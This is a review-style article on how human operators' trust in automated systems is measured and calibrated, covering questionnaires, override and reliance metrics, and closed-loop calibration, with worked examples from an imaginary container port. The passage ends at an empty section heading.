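# Continuous measurement and closed-loop calibration of operator trust in human-machine teams

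## Trust, reliance and calibration

People who supervise automated systems must decide, case by case, how much to rely on them. Trust calibration refers both to how well an operator's trust in a system matches the quality of the system's work and to the process of improving that match. Human factors researchers have mostly measured trust with questionnaires, which interrupt the task and measure trust only occasionally. In continuous measurement, a computer instead keeps a running estimate of trust based on the operator's actions or on signals from the brain, skin, heart and eyes. In closed-loop calibration, the system then uses that estimate to correct trust that is too high or too low.

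The idea of calibrating trust is almost forty years old. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace it to a model of people and decision aids that Muir published in 1987. Operators can trust automation too much or too little, and Lee and See (2004) open their review, *Trust in Automation*, with examples of both. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, call Lee and See's review the most cited work on the subject.

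### One operator and one system

Take a clerk at the gate of a container port. A camera system reads the code painted on each container and enters it in the port's records. The clerk sees the picture and the reading, and she can let the reading stand or type in her own. The system also inspects the door seals and asks her to hold any truck whose seal looks broken. (The port is imaginary, and so are all the numbers attached to it below.)

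Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a system will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The operator is uncertain because she can't tell at a glance whether a reading is right, and vulnerable because a misrouted container will be her problem. Reliance and compliance are actions rather than attitudes. She relies on the system when she lets a reading stand, and complies when she holds the truck after the system prompts her to. The system's trustworthiness is how often its readings are correct in today's light and weather.

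Lee and See distinguish attitude from action by treating trust as an attitude in a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere. The clerk may accept readings she doubts because forty trucks are waiting and she has no time to check, or retype codes she trusts because the night is slow. Her confidence in herself also matters. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automatic aid that performed exactly as well as they did. Heavy reliance is therefore only weak evidence of high trust until someone has ruled out the queue, the workload and the operator's opinion of her own skill as explanations.

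Much of the literature blurs the line between trust and reliance. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) notes that many studies of system performance define or measure trust as reliance or compliance. Mehrotra and colleagues found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust, and they report that researchers confuse it with appropriate reliance. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) instead defines trust as a process in which a person keeps setting and revising a policy for dealing with another agent under risk. To interpret a claim to have measured trust, readers therefore need to know which of these things the instrument recorded.

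### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two ways of getting reliance wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. They added a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effects on the people still doing it. The usual account ties over-trust to misuse and under-trust to disuse. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the port's seal inspection shows why it does not always hold.

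Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and attribute many of them to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose one seal in a thousand is broken, and the system detects 95% of broken seals but wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Out of 100,000 containers, 100 have broken seals and 95 of those raise an alarm, but so do 4,995 containers with sound seals. Fewer than two alarms in a hundred are real. A clerk who starts waving flagged containers through is neglecting the aid, but her low opinion of its alarms is accurate, so only a better alarm would help her.

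She should judge the system's silence quite differently, because only five of the 94,910 containers that raise no alarm have a broken seal. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance from reliance for this kind of case. In his narrower usage, compliance is acting on a warning, and reliance is taking no action when there is none. An operator can reasonably be low on one and high on the other with the same device at the same time.

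### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and capability with three properties. Calibration is the overall correspondence between the two. Resolution is how far trust changes when capability changes, and an operator can have good calibration but poor resolution. Suppose the camera reads 93% of codes correctly in dry weather, 80% in drizzle and 67% in heavy rain, and a second clerk expects 82%, 80% and 78%. Over equal periods of each kind of weather, his average expectation matches the camera's average accuracy exactly, but he over-trusts it by 11 points in heavy rain and under-trusts it by 11 in dry weather.

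Specificity is whether operators' trust differs between the parts of a system (functional specificity) and between moments (temporal specificity). The evidence on functional specificity conflicts. Lee and See cite simulated process-control studies in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. De Visser and colleagues describe a drone-supervision experiment with a different result. Participants worked with four automated agents that identified targets, and in one condition the first agent was right only 70% of the time while the other three made no errors. Participants who received information about each agent's accuracy trusted the faulty one least, but they also trusted the three perfect agents less, and checked their work more, than participants whose four agents were all perfect. Without that information, participants'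 trust ratings did not differ reliably between the agents. Lee and See suggest that functional specificity depends on operators' goals and what the display shows them. That would explain some of these results, but not why participants who had accurate information about each agent still trusted the perfect ones less.

### The gap, with numbers

Lucas and colleagues treat calibration as the difference between believed and actual trustworthiness. A working system has access to neither quantity directly, only to estimates, so the signed gap it can compute is

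gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness.

A positive gap means over-trust and a negative gap means under-trust. In practice, the gap also needs a tolerance band, a range around zero within which the system does not intervene. The band is an engineering convenience, not part of the definition of calibration.

Now suppose the first clerk expects 90% of readings to be correct, based on her experience on dry days. Today it is raining hard and the true figure is 67%, so the gap is 0.90 − 0.67 = +0.23. Suppose also that a check takes 20 seconds and always catches a wrong code, while each wrong code she misses loses her two minutes later. Checking then saves time whenever more than one reading in six is wrong, or less than about 83% are correct. She expects only one error in ten, so she sensibly doesn't check and expects to lose 20 minutes per hundred containers. She actually loses 66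 minutes, when checking every container would have taken about 33.

The gap does damage because 90% and 67% lie on opposite sides of the break-even point. A clerk who expects 60% from a system that delivers 37% has the same gap of 0.23 but loses nothing, since she checks everything either way. This may partly explain a finding the National Academies committee cites, that calibrated trust alone has not been enough to improve performance. The committee adds that it can still be right to rely on a system that does the task worse than a person would, if this frees the person for something more important.

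A real operator may not notice the rain's effect and adjust. Lee and See cite estimates of the reliability below which trust falls steeply: 90%, 70% and 60%, depending on the system and the setting. Operators' actions may be slower to change than their trust. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites work suggesting that people may keep depending on a diagnostic aid whose reliability has dropped below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. The clerk, at 67%, is below that level.

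The width of the band has to reflect how imprecise the two estimates are. If the 67% comes from 30 spot checks, 20 of them correct, its standard error is about 0.09. If the trust estimate has a standard error of 0.10, the standard error of the gap is about 0.13. With a band of plus or minus 0.10 and normally distributed errors, the system would find a gap about 45% of the time in an operator whose trust was exactly right. A wider band causes fewer needless interruptions but misses more real over-trust.

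A deeper difficulty with the subtraction is that it puts both quantities on one scale. Lee and See draw calibration this way, with trust on one axis, capability on the other and a diagonal for the perfect match. But the clerk's "90%" is strictly a belief about performance, and in their scheme beliefs only underlie trust. They name two further grounds for trust, process (whether the system's methods suit the situation) and purpose (whether people are using it as its designers intended), and neither is expressed as a percentage. A score of five out of seven on a questionnaire has no natural equivalent in correct readings either, so someone has to choose the conversion. The National Academies committee also points to evidence that distrust is a separate construct, related to trust but not just its low end. If so, a single number can't describe an operator who has a good deal of both. The subtraction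 is a defensible shortcut for a narrow, repeated task with right and wrong answers, but less so as the task becomes more open.

### Trust that lasts and trust that moves

An operator's general trust in machines can differ from their trust in a particular machine at a given moment. In their review *Trust in Automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) sorted the findings of 127 studies into three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the setting and the operator's state at the time. Learned trust comes from what the operator knows about the particular system, and some of it changes as they use the system.

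Dispositional trust is moderately stable. Lee and See report a correlation of 0.56 between scores taken seven months apart on a well-known scale of trust in other people. Dispositional trust also does not reliably predict misuse. In a study they cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%, although the scale's name suggests that high scorers would detect fewer.

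Learned trust can change within a single session. In *The More You Know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) repeatedly asked people about their trust during a ride in a simulated automated car. Trust rose as the car performed well, fell after it handed back control or malfunctioned, and recovered during the error-free driving that followed. In a second experiment, participants who had learned beforehand about possible malfunctions showed no such drop. The first experiment had only 31 participants, with an average age of 24, and all the trust measurements were self-reported. Still, a survey at the end of the drive would have missed the drop, and a running estimate of trust has to follow changes on this scale.

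### The loop

A loop between trust and reliance exists already, without any engineering. Lee and See describe it: an operator who distrusts a system doesn't use it, so she sees little of what it can do, and her trust has no chance to grow. An operator who trusts it watches it less and misses occasional faults, and her trust goes on rising. Two people who start only slightly apart can end up at full manual and full automatic control. (Equations for such changes belong to the models of changing trust.)

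The engineered loop adds a second circuit, in which the system estimates the operator's trust from her behaviour, her bodily signals or both. It compares that estimate with its own trustworthiness under present conditions. If the gap falls outside the band, the system acts, then estimates again to see whether the gap has closed. De Visser and colleagues call these steps measure, assess and adapt. They call the two kinds of correction dampening, which lowers expectations that are too high, and repair, which restores trust that is too low. At the port, dampening might be a notice that rain has cut today's accuracy to about two codes in three. The system can also change the operator's work instead of sending her a message. In a flight simulation that Lee and See cite, handing a monitoring task back to people for ten minutes substantially improved their later detection of the automation's failures.

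The loop's response depends on the figure it compares with the clerk's 90%. If the camera system's self-assessment is based on dry weather and still comes out at 92% in the rain, the gap appears to be −0.02. That is well inside the band, so the loop does nothing while she loses her 66 minutes.

The sensing step depends on the kind of supervision. The clerk approves each reading, which produces a decision and a response time for every container. Someone who only monitors, such as the operator of an automatic pump controller, may do nothing for an hour, which is as consistent with well-placed trust as with inattention. If he takes over, he can no longer see what the controller would have done. Lee and See give this as one reason why trust doesn't fully recover after a machine improves. The clerk, by contrast, can still see the camera's code when she types in her own.

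Monitoring also competes with other work. Lee and See cite experiments in which people with several tasks missed failures of highly reliable automation, while people whose only task was to watch caught almost all of them. According to the project page for the University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams* (2019), operators who over-trust a machine let it run too long without intervening, and those who under-trust it spend too long supervising it at the expense of other tasks. When an operator seldom touches the controls, most of his measurable behaviour may be where he looks and for how long.

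## What questionnaires measure and where they fall short

The simplest way to find out whether an operator trusts a machine he seldom touches is to ask him. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) lists 30 ways researchers have measured trust in automation, 16 of which are forms of self-report. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires.

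### The main instruments

The most cited trust questionnaire is a 12-item checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "the system is dependable" or "I am confident in the system". The other five express distrust, such as that the system is deceptive or that using it will end in harm. Some researchers reverse the distrust answers, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 into one number. Others average trust and distrust separately.

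The scoring method matters most for people whose combined scores fall near the middle. Suppose an experienced clerk at the port trusts the camera in dry weather, has learned to distrust it in rain, and answers 6 to all 12 statements. A clerk on his first shift has no grounds for either attitude and answers 2 throughout. Their combined scores are 4.3 and 3.7, both close to the midpoint of 4. Averaging the trust and distrust statements separately shows the difference, because the experienced clerk scores 6 on both and the new clerk scores 2 on both.

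The Trust of Automated Systems Test, which Wojton and colleagues published in 2020, has nine items in two parts, one on how well respondents think they understand the system and the other on how well they think it performs. Kohn and colleagues class both as judgements of trustworthiness rather than trust itself. Schaefer's scale for robots has 40 items, and a 14-item version suits automation better. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in a certain way. An answer such as "dependable 80% of the time" is not an error rate, which limits its use in computing a calibration gap.

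Shorter instruments go back to the 1990s. Lee and Moray asked operators of a simulated plant, "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?" They later added a question about operators' confidence in their own ability to do the job, and predicted that people would rely on the automation when trust exceeded self-confidence. The newer Situational Trust Scale has eight items, or six in its version for automated driving. In Desai's method, operators report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since their last answer.

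According to Kohn and colleagues, the most common measure is one that the researchers wrote themselves, usually a single question about how much the person trusts the system. This makes results hard to compare between studies. Even researchers who start from a validated questionnaire often reword it, and few check whether the new wording still measures the same thing.

### One attitude or two

Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the low end of trust because the two correlated almost perfectly in their data, at −0.95 to −0.96. Scharowski and colleagues tested whether this holds for AI. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. Each participant saw one system work well and the other fail. The failing chatbot claimed that the sky is brown, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. Participants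 filled in the checklist after each video, with "AI" in place of "system".

Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70 this time, which is strong but far from perfect. Scharowski and colleagues then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well an assumed number of underlying attitudes, or factors, accounts for the pattern of answers. The one-factor model missed all three of their thresholds for a good fit, while the two-factor model met two but had an approximation error of 0.103, above the target of less than 0.06. Two scores therefore describe the answers better than one, though still not very well. The researchers recommend reporting trust and distrust separately and never adding them together, and they note that an earlier validation study on automation also found two factors.

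They also acknowledge that people may respond differently to negatively worded statements whatever the subject, which alone can split a questionnaire's items into two groups. They support the case for two real attitudes by pointing out that trust correlated with positive emotions at 0.41, and distrust at only −0.17. But a habit of answering all favourable-sounding items alike could also produce that pattern.

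The checklist easily separated good systems from bad ones. Average trust was 4.57 for the accurate chatbot and 2.00 for the inaccurate one, and the two cars scored 4.10 and 2.06. But the chatbot test was easy, because the inaccurate chatbot got the colour of the sky wrong. At the port, the checklist would have to register a fall in accuracy from 93% to 80% when drizzle sets in. The participants also only watched, so they were never vulnerable to the system's mistakes. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises a related doubt, that surveys written for human colleagues or ordinary automation may miss what is particular to teams that include autonomous agents.

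Kohn and colleagues report two more weaknesses of the checklist. It was less sensitive than other measures in one comparison, and Gutzwiller and colleagues found that it was biased toward positive answers. If this bias raises everyone's ratings by half a point, a comparison between two displays is unaffected because the error cancels, but in a closed loop the extra half point looks like over-trust.

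### The complaints about self-report

The most practical complaint about questionnaires is that they interrupt the work. Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that stopping people to administer a scale can change the task and lower their performance. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*, give the example of a search and rescue mission, where answering a survey takes time away from victims. Longer questionnaires make this worse. At five seconds an item, the Jian checklist takes a minute and Schaefer's full scale takes more than three. Researchers therefore tend to give the long questionnaires between blocks of work or at the end.

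A questionnaire given at the end of a task relies on memory. Both reviews warn that people may misreport how they felt during a task when they look back on it, although neither tests this on operators. Asking only once also reduces a whole session to one number. Suppose an operator would rate her trust at 5 for the first fifty minutes of an hour and at 2 for the last ten, after a fault. Asked at the end, she would answer 2, but her average over the hour is 4.5. Kohn and colleagues describe a proposal to use the "area under the trust curve" instead, which adds up trust over time and compares it with the automation's reliability. This requires many readings, like those Kraus and colleagues took during their simulated drive.

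The evidence on social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, is weaker. Ficke and colleagues cite two papers, from 1961 and 1981, both older than Muir's 1987 model of trust in decision aids. The bias is plausible, but papers that old can't show how strong it is among people who supervise machines, or even whether it raises or lowers the trust they report. An operator might overstate her trust in a system her employer has just bought, or understate it to seem vigilant.

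A more basic complaint is that many questionnaires mix different states of mind. By Kohn and colleagues' classification, seven of the 16 kinds of self-report combine judgements of a system's trustworthiness with trust itself. Some also come close to measuring intentions. Mayer and Davis's 1999 scale, borrowed from studies of trust within organisations, defines trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party. If a questionnaire asks about intentions, such as whether the clerk would let the next reading stand, her answer will depend on the length of the queue as well as on the camera. That answer may predict what she does better than a pure measure of attitude would, partly because the queue also influences her actions.

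### Why researchers keep asking

Despite these faults, a questionnaire answer is the most direct evidence of an attitude. Kohn and colleagues report that ratings respond to changes in an automated system's reliability, and that they correlate with behaviour but don't match it closely. Critics treat this mismatch as evidence against self-report, but it could equally be evidence against behaviour as a measure of trust. For example, when a long queue makes the clerk accept readings she doubts, her doubt shows only in her questionnaire answer.

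Bodily signals might one day offer another way to measure trust in automation, but Kohn and colleagues judged that researchers had not yet realized much of that potential. For now, sensing studies commonly train their models using people's ratings of trust as labels, so even a model that predicted those ratings perfectly would reproduce any systematic error in them.

### Asking more often

The US Army's Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit lets a researcher schedule in advance who will answer which questionnaire and when. Neubauer, Fitzhugh and colleagues (2023) describe version 1.0 in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Software Development Documentation and User Guide*. It includes four questionnaires on a person's general tendency to trust and six on trust in a particular system, including the Jian checklist. Team members respond on a tablet, phone or computer, and the software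 scores and plots their answers almost immediately. A second module analyses the team's communication, including who talks to whom and how often. Measures of behaviour and bodily signals were planned but not yet included.

Better timing doesn't shorten the questionnaires, and one of the ten, Schaefer's scale, has 40 items. The toolkit's labels also don't fully identify which questions people answered. It lists a 12-item scale from Muir and Moray (1996), but Kohn and colleagues describe the measure from that work as having two items. A more serious limitation is that the display shows high trust in green and low trust in red, so an operator who fully trusts a failing system appears in green. The person reading the screen needs separate information about how well the system is working.

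Many researchers use a single question or slider instead of a longer questionnaire, sometimes in a small window that pauses the simulation. Ficke and colleagues describe the objections that one item can't separate the different grounds for trust and that respondents each apply their own definition of the word. They also argue in favor of single items, because most people have a workable sense of what trusting something means and one item can catch changes as they happen. Using one item also makes it feasible to ask about several agents separately. In the experiment with four automated agents that de Visser and colleagues describe, the Jian checklist would take 48 answers per round, while a slider would take four.

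Kohn and colleagues point out that a single rating of mental workload has proved as accurate as much longer surveys. When they wrote, it was not yet known whether the same was true of trust. They advise researchers who need a quick measure to take an item from a longer, tested scale rather than invent one.

### The Continuous Online Numerical Score

In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) had operators rate their trust during the task. Their Continuous Online Numerical Score runs from 1 (no trust in the system's recommendations) to 5 (total trust). Operators press one key to raise their rating by a point, another to lower it and a third to leave it unchanged. They can do this at any time, and a prompt flashes 30 seconds after their last report. In the experiment, a researcher reminded them aloud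 if they left the prompt unanswered for a minute. An operator who answered every prompt immediately would give about two dozen ratings in a 12-minute mission.

The 28 participants used four or eight simulated drones to find survivors of a tornado in Houston and bring them supplies. The system recommended flight paths. Every three minutes it switched without warning between good recommendations and poor ones, which might take a drone out of the search area or through smoke. Participants could accept or reject a recommendation with or without checking it first.

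Participants checked 81% of the 841 sets of recommendations. Their most recent trust rating was related to what they did next, and they were more likely to accept recommendations unread when they had reported high trust. The evidence for this is thin, since participants accepted only 23 sets unread and rejected 96. The statistical test also treated 749 responses as independent, although they came from 28 people. The ratings did not correlate meaningfully with mission performance.

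Hartzler and colleagues conclude that collecting the score causes minimal disruption, but their experiment could not test this because nobody flew the missions without giving ratings. Participants often ignored the prompts until a researcher stepped in, and the team acknowledges that these reminders may have added to the participants' workload. The experiment also could not show whether repeated prompts change trust itself. A prompt every half minute might make people look harder for errors, or encourage them to repeat their last answer, which stayed visible on the screen. Measuring either the disruption or the effect on trust would require a comparison group that does the same task without ratings, and the follow-up study did not include one.

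That follow-up, *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), used the same score, this time in an F-16 simulator. Half of the 28 participants were military pilots, averaging almost 1,600 flight hours, and the other half had little or no flying experience. Participants directed uncrewed aircraft against simulated air defences in four missions of up to 15 minutes. Each mission had five possible targets, some of them decoys, and the system gave a confidence figure for each, which could be misleading. Participants entered their trust on a tablet in the cockpit. After attacking or dismissing a target, they received a report on whether they had been right.

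Average trust was 3.82 in missions with good or initially good recommendations, and 2.37 in the others. Scielzo and Lin gave more weight in these averages to ratings that came soon after a report, so the figures partly reflect people's immediate reactions to news of success or failure. The averages correlated at 0.59 with an adapted version of Schaefer's questionnaire, which participants filled in after each mission. The two measures therefore shared about a third of their variance. Faulty memory and the content of the questions could each explain some of the difference.

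Ratings did not shift significantly when the system's accuracy changed partway through a mission, which is the most important result for a measure meant to follow trust from minute to minute. Scielzo and Lin suggest that first impressions fixed people's trust. The 2023 experiment gives this some support, because participants rejected more of the good recommendations in missions that had opened with poor ones. But a five-point score may also be too coarse to pick up the change. The paper also gives two different accuracy schedules for two of its four missions. According to the results section, the third mission opened with three good recommendations, but the design table lists all five as inaccurate. The claim about first impressions depends on which schedule is correct.

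The paper's discussion section also links the score to performance, but its results section reports no significant relationship. The questionnaire given after the mission did correlate with how accurately participants identified targets, at 0.41, perhaps because they already knew how the mission had gone when they answered it. CAE USA, which employs both authors, funded the study, and its staff had helped develop the score.

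### Asking people whether their trust is calibrated

All these instruments measure at most the operator's trust, which is one side of the calibration gap. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, tried to measure how well trust matched performance by asking people to judge it. In May and June 2026, 342 AI users in South Korea each chose a system they had used and answered questions about it on a five-point scale. Three items asked about calibration, including whether respondents' trust matched the system's performance and whether they could tell when to trust it.

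People who trusted their system more also thought their trust was better calibrated, with a standardised coefficient of 0.63. Rehman calls this perceived calibration and says the result may only mean that people who trust a system are confident in their own trust, even when it is excessive. The survey did not measure how well any of the systems performed or record which ones people had in mind, so nobody can check whether their trust matched the systems' accuracy.

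## Laboratory experiments on overrides and other behaviour

Researchers can measure trust without interrupting operators by recording what operators already do in their work. Such an embedded measure needs only a log of the system's outputs and the operator's actions, with the time of each, and can give a new reading with every action. Kohn and colleagues found nine kinds of behavioural measure in use, most of them simple ratios or times.

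### How researchers calculate the measures

| Measure | Usual calculation | Usual sign of higher trust |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Outputs the operator rejected, reversed or took over ÷ outputs she could have overridden | Lower |
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the system's ÷ all answers | Higher |
| Switch rate | Answers changed to the system's ÷ cases where the operator's first answer differed from it | Higher |
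| Checking rate | Outputs the operator checked before deciding ÷ all outputs | Lower |
| Time engaged | Time with the automation switched on ÷ total task time | Higher |
| Decision time | Seconds from a recommendation to the operator's decision | Shorter |
| Response time | Seconds from an alarm or fault to the operator's reaction | Longer |
| Time before taking over | Seconds of automatic control before the operator takes over | Longer |

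Trust shortens decision time, because an operator who trusts a recommendation accepts it quickly. It can lengthen response time, because an operator who trusts an automatic controller may have stopped watching it and so reacts slowly when an alarm sounds. Kohn and colleagues describe the evidence on response time as mixed. Time before taking over cannot always be measured, because many operators never take over. If an operator leaves the controller alone throughout a 60-second trial, analysts know only that her time is longer than 60 seconds. Analysts who drop such trials lose the operators who may trust the system most.

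A high agreement rate doesn't prove that the operator used the system. Suppose a clerk judges whether containers are damaged without looking at a camera system's answers. She is right 95% of the time and the system is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right in 85.5% of cases and both are wrong in 0.5%, so they agree in 86%. Some researchers therefore ask for the operator's answer first, then show the system's answer and count only the cases where the two differ. This is a cleaner measure, but the operator has to judge every case twice, and in this example only 14 cases in a hundred would be usable.

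Checking and agreement can also change independently. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. Participants could search the web or follow links before answering. Some saw the model's uncertainty marked for each word, some for each reasoning step, some as one figure for the whole answer, and the rest not at all. Marking individual words raised agreement with the model. Marking reasoning steps reduced outside checking but did not raise agreement. Measuring agreement alone would have missed this drop in checking. Interpreting the drop as increased trust might also be wrong, since participants may have been using the uncertainty display instead of searching.

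Papers also use the term "reliance" for quite different acts. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) defines compliance as switching automation on after a prompt, delegation as switching it on unprompted, and reliance as the share of time it stays on. Meyer defines reliance as inaction when a warning device is silent.

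### Two operators with the same override rate

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 90 of 100 cases. Two operators each reverse 10 of its answers, so both have an override rate of 10%. The first reverses the 10 wrong answers, and the team gets all 100 cases right. The second reverses 10 answers at random. On average, nine of those were right and one was wrong, so the team gets 82 cases right.

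| | System right (90 cases) | System wrong (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First operator accepts | 90 | 0 |
| First operator reverses | 0 | 10 |
| Second operator accepts (average) | 81 | 9 |
| Second operator reverses (average) | 9 | 1 |

The four cells for each operator give two error rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

under-reliance rate = right answers reversed ÷ all right answers

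Both rates are zero for the first operator. The second has an over-reliance rate of 9/10 (90%) and an under-reliance rate of 9/90 (10%). If *p* is the system's accuracy, *O* the over-reliance rate and *U* the under-reliance rate, the team's accuracy is *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*). For the second operator that is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The override rate is the same for both operators, so it can't measure calibration unless the overrides are split by whether the system was right.

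The system would have scored 90 without the second operator. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) cites real experiments in which people also lowered the team's accuracy below the automation's own because they failed to recognise good recommendations.

Even the split rates don't measure trust directly, because they also depend on how well an operator can spot errors. Suppose a third operator correctly expects the system to be right 90% of the time but can't tell which answers are wrong. Her best policy is to accept everything. The team then scores 90, and her over-reliance rate is 100%, although her trust is perfectly calibrated. A high over-reliance rate might therefore call for better evidence on the screen rather than a warning about trust.

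A running estimate is also difficult because the cases that reveal over-reliance arrive slowly. A system that is right 90% of the time makes only 10 errors in 100 cases. If an operator catches seven of them, her estimated over-reliance rate is 30%, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Experimenters address this by making their systems err more often, as Villavicencio and colleagues did. But people who see frequent errors have more reason to check, so the rates may not apply to a system that fails once in a thousand cases. Experimenters also know the right answer to every case, whereas in a working system it may come late or not at all, which is a central problem for override records.

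### The docking experiment

*Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness* (Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues, University of Colorado Boulder, 2023) tested how closely an embedded measure follows stated trust. Fifteen people aged 19 to 32 each performed 12 simulated dockings with a space station. In each docking, they steered with a joystick for 50 seconds to keep the station in the crosshairs, then had 20 seconds to set their craft to 100 or 200 volts to match the station.

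An automated aid recommended one of the two settings, and it was right in nine of the 12 trials. Participants could also watch a voltage gauge, whose needle was noisy at first and steadied as the station came closer. They earned a bonus for a correct setting and a smaller one for a quick decision. Waiting for the gauge to settle could lose them the smaller bonus, which gave them a reason to rely on the aid.

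The aid gave right advice in 135 of the 180 trials, and participants followed it every time. They rejected 35 of its 45 wrong recommendations and followed the other 10. Their under-reliance rate was therefore zero and their over-reliance rate was 22%. They chose correctly in 94% of trials, while the aid was right in 75%. The gauge explains much of this success, since it helped them tell good advice from bad. Some of the 135 agreements may therefore have come from participants who had read the gauge and would have chosen the same setting without the aid.

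Kintz and colleagues used the number of seconds a participant took to confirm a setting to estimate trust. After each trial, participants filled in the Jian checklist before learning whether they had been right. Each extra second went with a checklist score about two points lower, but decision time explained only 8% of the variation in scores. For participants whose data had not been used to fit the model, its predictions were slightly worse than guessing the average score.

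Adding information about the trial, such as how strongly the gauge supported or contradicted the aid, raised the share of variation explained to 30%. Adding what participants had reported about themselves beforehand raised it to 65%. On a similar measure, where 1 is perfect, the model's predictions of an unseen participant's scores improved from 0.18 to 0.48. Kintz and colleagues conclude that a model can estimate trust accurately by combining embedded measures with other data, but that researchers should not treat an embedded measure as trust itself.

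The larger model is not entirely unobtrusive, because the background item it kept was a questionnaire score for how inclined people were to monitor automation. Part of its success therefore came from predicting one questionnaire with another. That score also stays the same throughout a session, so it can help show which participants trust the aid more, but not when a participant's trust changes, which a closed loop must detect. In addition, the sign of the gauge variable depended on whether the aid's advice was correct. A working system would not have that information, although it could probably use the direction of the needle instead.

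Personalising the model didn't solve the problem. When Kintz and colleagues fitted separate parameters for each person, the share of variation explained rose to 78%, but the score for predicting a single left-out trial fell from 0.55 to 0.22 on the same scale. This is typical of overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in a small sample, and there were only 12 trials per person. The researchers had also left two of the 15 participants out of the trust analysis because their ratings hardly varied, but a real system would still have to deal with such operators.

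### Measures for a search-and-rescue team

The docking task had one aid and one decision per trial. In *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task*, Ficke, Addis and colleagues (2023) set out to measure trust in several agents at once over an hour-long mission. Participants search houses for survivors, enemies and explosive devices, helped by two subteams, each with a drone and a ground vehicle. Drones can reach rooftops and ground vehicles can clear rubble, which participants cannot do themselves. At about 10, 30 or 50 minutes, an agent makes a serious mistake, such as missing a bomb that then kills civilians.

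The researchers used a framework of eight criteria to choose their measures. Four concern whether a measure detects different levels of trust, helps explain them, separates trust from other states and gives consistent scores. The other four are how much it disrupts the task, how often it yields data, what it costs and how much work it takes to collect and analyse. Multi-item questionnaires did well on sensitivity, reliability and explanation. Behavioural measures also did well on explanation, and they provide frequent data without interrupting anyone.

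The researchers reviewed 167 papers on how trust changes in human-agent teams, 38 of which used unobtrusive measures, and listed ten suitable behaviours. They then matched these to what the simulation could record. Accepting an agent's request for help counts as a sign of trust. Opening the menu of performance statistics, sending an agent a "nudge" to work faster or more carefully, and answering an agent quickly count as signs of lower trust. The researchers included quick answers because they reasoned that a wary participant is more alert. The software can count each action for a single agent, all drones, all ground vehicles, a subteam or the whole team.

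Some of these signs could easily be wrong. A participant who doubts an agent may be the first to accept its request for help. Someone who can't clear rubble has to use the ground vehicle however little she trusts it, and a nudge to hurry may only mean that time is short. Ficke and colleagues planned to test the measures against an eight-item questionnaire, given before, during and after the mission, and a single question asked every ten minutes. They published while still collecting data, so the proposed signs are hypotheses.

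Speech is the least developed of these sources. Ficke and colleagues planned to convert recordings to text, search them for keywords, and count the matches per minute or per message. Kintz and colleagues used speech to measure situation awareness (how well operators know what is going on), not trust. Participants called out each 10% of fuel they used and each whole unit of distance to the station, and a callout was successful if it came within two seconds of the event. The share of successful callouts explained about 6% of the variation in how participants rated their own awareness. Neither experiment shows that any feature of an operator's speech varies with trust.

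### How closely reliance follows stated trust

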